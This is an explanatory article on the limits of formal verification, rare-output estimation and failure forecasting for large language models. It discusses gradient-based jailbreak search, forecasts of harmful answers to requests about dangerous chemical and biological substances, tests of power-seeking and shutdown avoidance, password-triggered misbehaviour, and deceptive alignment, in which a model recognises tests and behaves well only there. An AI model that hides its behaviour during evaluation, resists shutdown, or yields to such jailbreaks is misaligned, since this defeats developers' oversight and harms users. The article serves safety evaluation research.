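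A checked proof still describes the ideal network. To find out whether the deployed network behaves differently, the engineer has to run ordinary test inputs on the deployed system, at the precision and with every batch size it will use. These tests would reveal the switches that Szász and colleagues triggered almost at once, because those switches ruin nearly every answer. The tests would not reveal the switch with 512 ones, because none of the eight environments set it off.

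## Does the approach carry over to large language models?

A large language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Such models are far larger than the networks that verifiers can handle. Ladner and colleagues list the sizes of the networks in the 2026 competition, and the last row adds Llama 3.1, an open language model that Meta released in 2024:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
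|---|---|---|
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 numbers |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 numbers |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 numbers |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 numbers |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | up to about 128,000 tokens |

The vision transformers are the models in this list most similar to a language model. Ladner and colleagues report that the models' developers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Llama 3.1 is more than five million times larger than these vision transformers.

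The input regions differ even more. An image benchmark covers small changes to one picture, while chatbot users can type anything. The small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10^140 different 30-token prompts. It is also unclear what a verifier should prove, because nobody has a formula for "harmful advice". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, lists both scale and such semantic properties as weaknesses of formal verification. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the main proof methods so far work only on small networks, although proofs of individual properties should become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

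For now, verifiers leave nearly the whole input space of a deployed language model undecided. The undecided part has a weight close to 1, so a proof no longer reduces the number of tests, and 3,000 passed tests still allow a failure probability of 0.1 percent. Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), and that probability would mean a million failures per billion queries.

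### What proofs can still cover

A verifier can handle a small network that works alongside a language model. The safeNLP benchmark contains two such networks. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical queries. Their developers built each box of paraphrases from variations of a sentence, which they generated by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase the sentence. An existing model, Sentence-BERT, then turned each variation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

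The proposers suggest using verified networks as filters in front of larger models. For example, a chatbot could give a fixed, truthful answer whenever the filter detects a question about the chatbot's identity, so the larger model would have no influence on that answer.

However, the proof applies to points in a box rather than directly to the sentences users type. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. Usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified box correspond to valid sentences, so a proof about infinitely many points may cover very few sentences that anyone would write. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box. Larger boxes capture more paraphrases but make the proofs harder. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes built from paraphrases capture more paraphrases and are easier to verify than boxes of a fixed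 size around a single sentence.

A box can also contain the wrong sentences. In one example, a user who likes chatting to humans asks "are you one?". A language model rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If the embeddings of both sentences lie in the same verified box, the proof guarantees that the filter misclassifies the rephrased question.

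The gap also affects counterexamples, because there is no general way to turn an embedding back into a sentence. The violations that verifiers found on safeNLP may not match any sentence a user could type. To find a real failure, a tester has to search through sentences and embed each one.

Compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues proposed in 2024, cover a whole transformer, but only a very small one. They prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy on a whole task, such as picking the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the model on all of them would prove its accuracy. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works to deal with many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and that more accurate explanations gave tighter limits.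 The main obstacle to larger models is that the small errors an explanation leaves out add up from one step to the next.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

If a proof is out of reach and random tests find nothing, a developer can try to estimate how rare a failure is. Wu and Hilton studied this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code, and asked how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular target. They chose targets with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

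Their more successful methods use importance sampling. They draw prompts from a distribution q that makes the target more likely, and weight each success by p/q, the prompt's original probability divided by its probability under q. Suppose the target appears once in 10 million ordinary prompts but once in 100 prompts from q, and each success has a weight of 0.00001. Then 65,536 draws give about 655 successes, and the estimate is 655 × 0.00001/65,536, or about one in 10 million.

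Wu and Hilton also adapted one attack so that, unlike PGD, it can be used for importance sampling. The attack finds "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by using gradients to replace one token at a time. They turned it into a random walk through prompts, and the walk's long-run distribution has a known form. This worked best on the larger models, but a simpler method that adjusts each token's probability separately did better on the smaller ones.

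Importance sampling still has to find prompts that produce the target, and if it finds none, the estimate is 0. *Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) avoids the need to find such prompts by working with the model's activations, the internal values the model uses to compute its output. It splits the activation for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 prompts therefore give 4.3 billion artificial activations, and QLD counts how many would produce the target.

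QLD was less accurate than importance sampling in these tests, but much better than random testing. Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case where estimation is easy even though search is hopeless. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. An estimate can therefore show a risk of failure even when nobody has a counterexample.

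In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise how this experiment scored the methods. The score is infinite when a method estimates a probability of 0, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

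They also propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target, makes slightly changed copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the population passes each of seven stages, the estimate is 0.1^7, or one in 10 million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than the strongest earlier one on the models with one and four layers, and about as well on the one with two. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method starts from a distribution fitted to the real activations, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how good that fit is.

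None of these estimates is an upper bound. They also concern a single token under an artificial distribution, whereas a harmful answer has many tokens and can take many forms. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for rigorous guarantees, but describes it as an open challenge to adapt rare-event methods to models that generate text step by step.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

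Jones and colleagues study full-sized models and ask what will happen when many more people use them. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the share of its answers that show the unwanted behaviour. It is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a probability of 0.001 shows that the prompt can produce the behaviour even if the model refused when tested.

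The forecast relies on a regular pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities. If the highest among n prompts is about Q(n), then −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose tests suggest a highest value of 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast multiplies it by two thirds again for every further tenfold increase:

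| Prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

Jones and colleagues fit the pattern to the ten highest values in the test set. They tried it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the values for all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4. Its forecasts were too low in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34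 percent for the main method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes a single run of the model to compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per prompt and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts in this test were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right three times out of four about when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

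Low probabilities can also add up across many prompts. If 500,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 percent.

A second set of experiments used multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Each prompt gave the model a different job description. On questions where no tested description made the model prefer the bad option, the forecast of that option's highest probability was wrong by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. The advantage is small, and a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in a real task.

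The method assumes that the most dangerous prompts continue the pattern of slightly less dangerous ones. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret password, prompts without the password may show no trend towards failure. The spike network had the same problem, because the margin outside the spike did not indicate the violation.

### When failed red-teaming says little

*Red-teaming* means trying to make a model misbehave before its users do. A failed attempt supports a claim about later use only if later inputs resemble those the red team tried, and they may not, for three common reasons.

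Adversaries choose their inputs and can repeat a promising prompt. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 percent succeeds at least once in 300 attempts about 95 percent of the time. The prompts in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not adapt to the model's answers, while real attackers learn from each refusal. New attack methods also keep appearing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* counts more than 400 papers on attacks on language models from 2023 to 2025, and more than 200 on defences. The miss rate a red team measures on known attacks doesn't cover methods invented later.

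The distribution of ordinary use also changes. Suppose a failure occurs once in a billion queries, and a new product makes the kind of prompt that triggers it 10,000 times more common. At a billion queries a day, the expected number of failures rises from one a day to 10,000, although the model hasn't changed.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that their models sometimes remark during an evaluation that it looks like a test. Such a remark makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, though it doesn't show that the model would otherwise have behaved worse.

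How much this weakens the evidence depends on the share of tests that the model recognises. If it recognises 99 percent of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The 95 percent confidence bound on its failure probability is then about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If it recognises every test, passing more of them adds no evidence. The developer usually can't measure this share, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

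A sound proof would not have this weakness, because it covers every input in the region, whether or not the model classifies it as a test. As a statistical substitute, Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive in use, then estimating how often a catastrophe occurs on inputs drawn from it. The estimator would need to work at extremely low probabilities, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model might do by accident.

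### Using such evidence in a safety argument

A safety argument sets out why a system is safe enough for a particular use. One reason to include estimates and forecasts is that they can distinguish models that ordinary tests cannot. Two models may both pass 1,000 tests, but if the highest elicitation probability is one in a trillion for the first and one in a hundred for the second, only the second needs urgent work. Forecasts can also direct the search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose which of two models should write the attack prompts. Their choice was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the choice mattered by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79 percent of the time.

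The argument against carrying the approach over is that its methods have been right only under conditions that a deployed model won't meet. The rare-output estimates come from transformers with at most four layers. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution. *Science of Safe AI* adds that testing lacks adequate measures of coverage and that many robustness methods assume artificially narrow threats. Someone deciding whether to release a model could overlook these limits when given a precise-looking probability.

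These objections are much more serious for a reassuring forecast than for a worrying one. If a forecast predicts harmful answers within 100,000 queries, the developer has a good reason to delay the release even if the figure is wrong by a factor of 50. A forecast of no harmful answers in a billion queries would need to be far more accurate than anyone has demonstrated, and it still would not account for an adversary with a new attack.

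A reassuring forecast is easier to defend when the developer can check it during a limited release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and updating the forecast as use grows. Real queries also reduce the problem of the model recognizing tests, because the model is actually in use. But the developer has to be able to restrict access before a failure occurs, and if the failure must never happen, even a limited release may be too risky.
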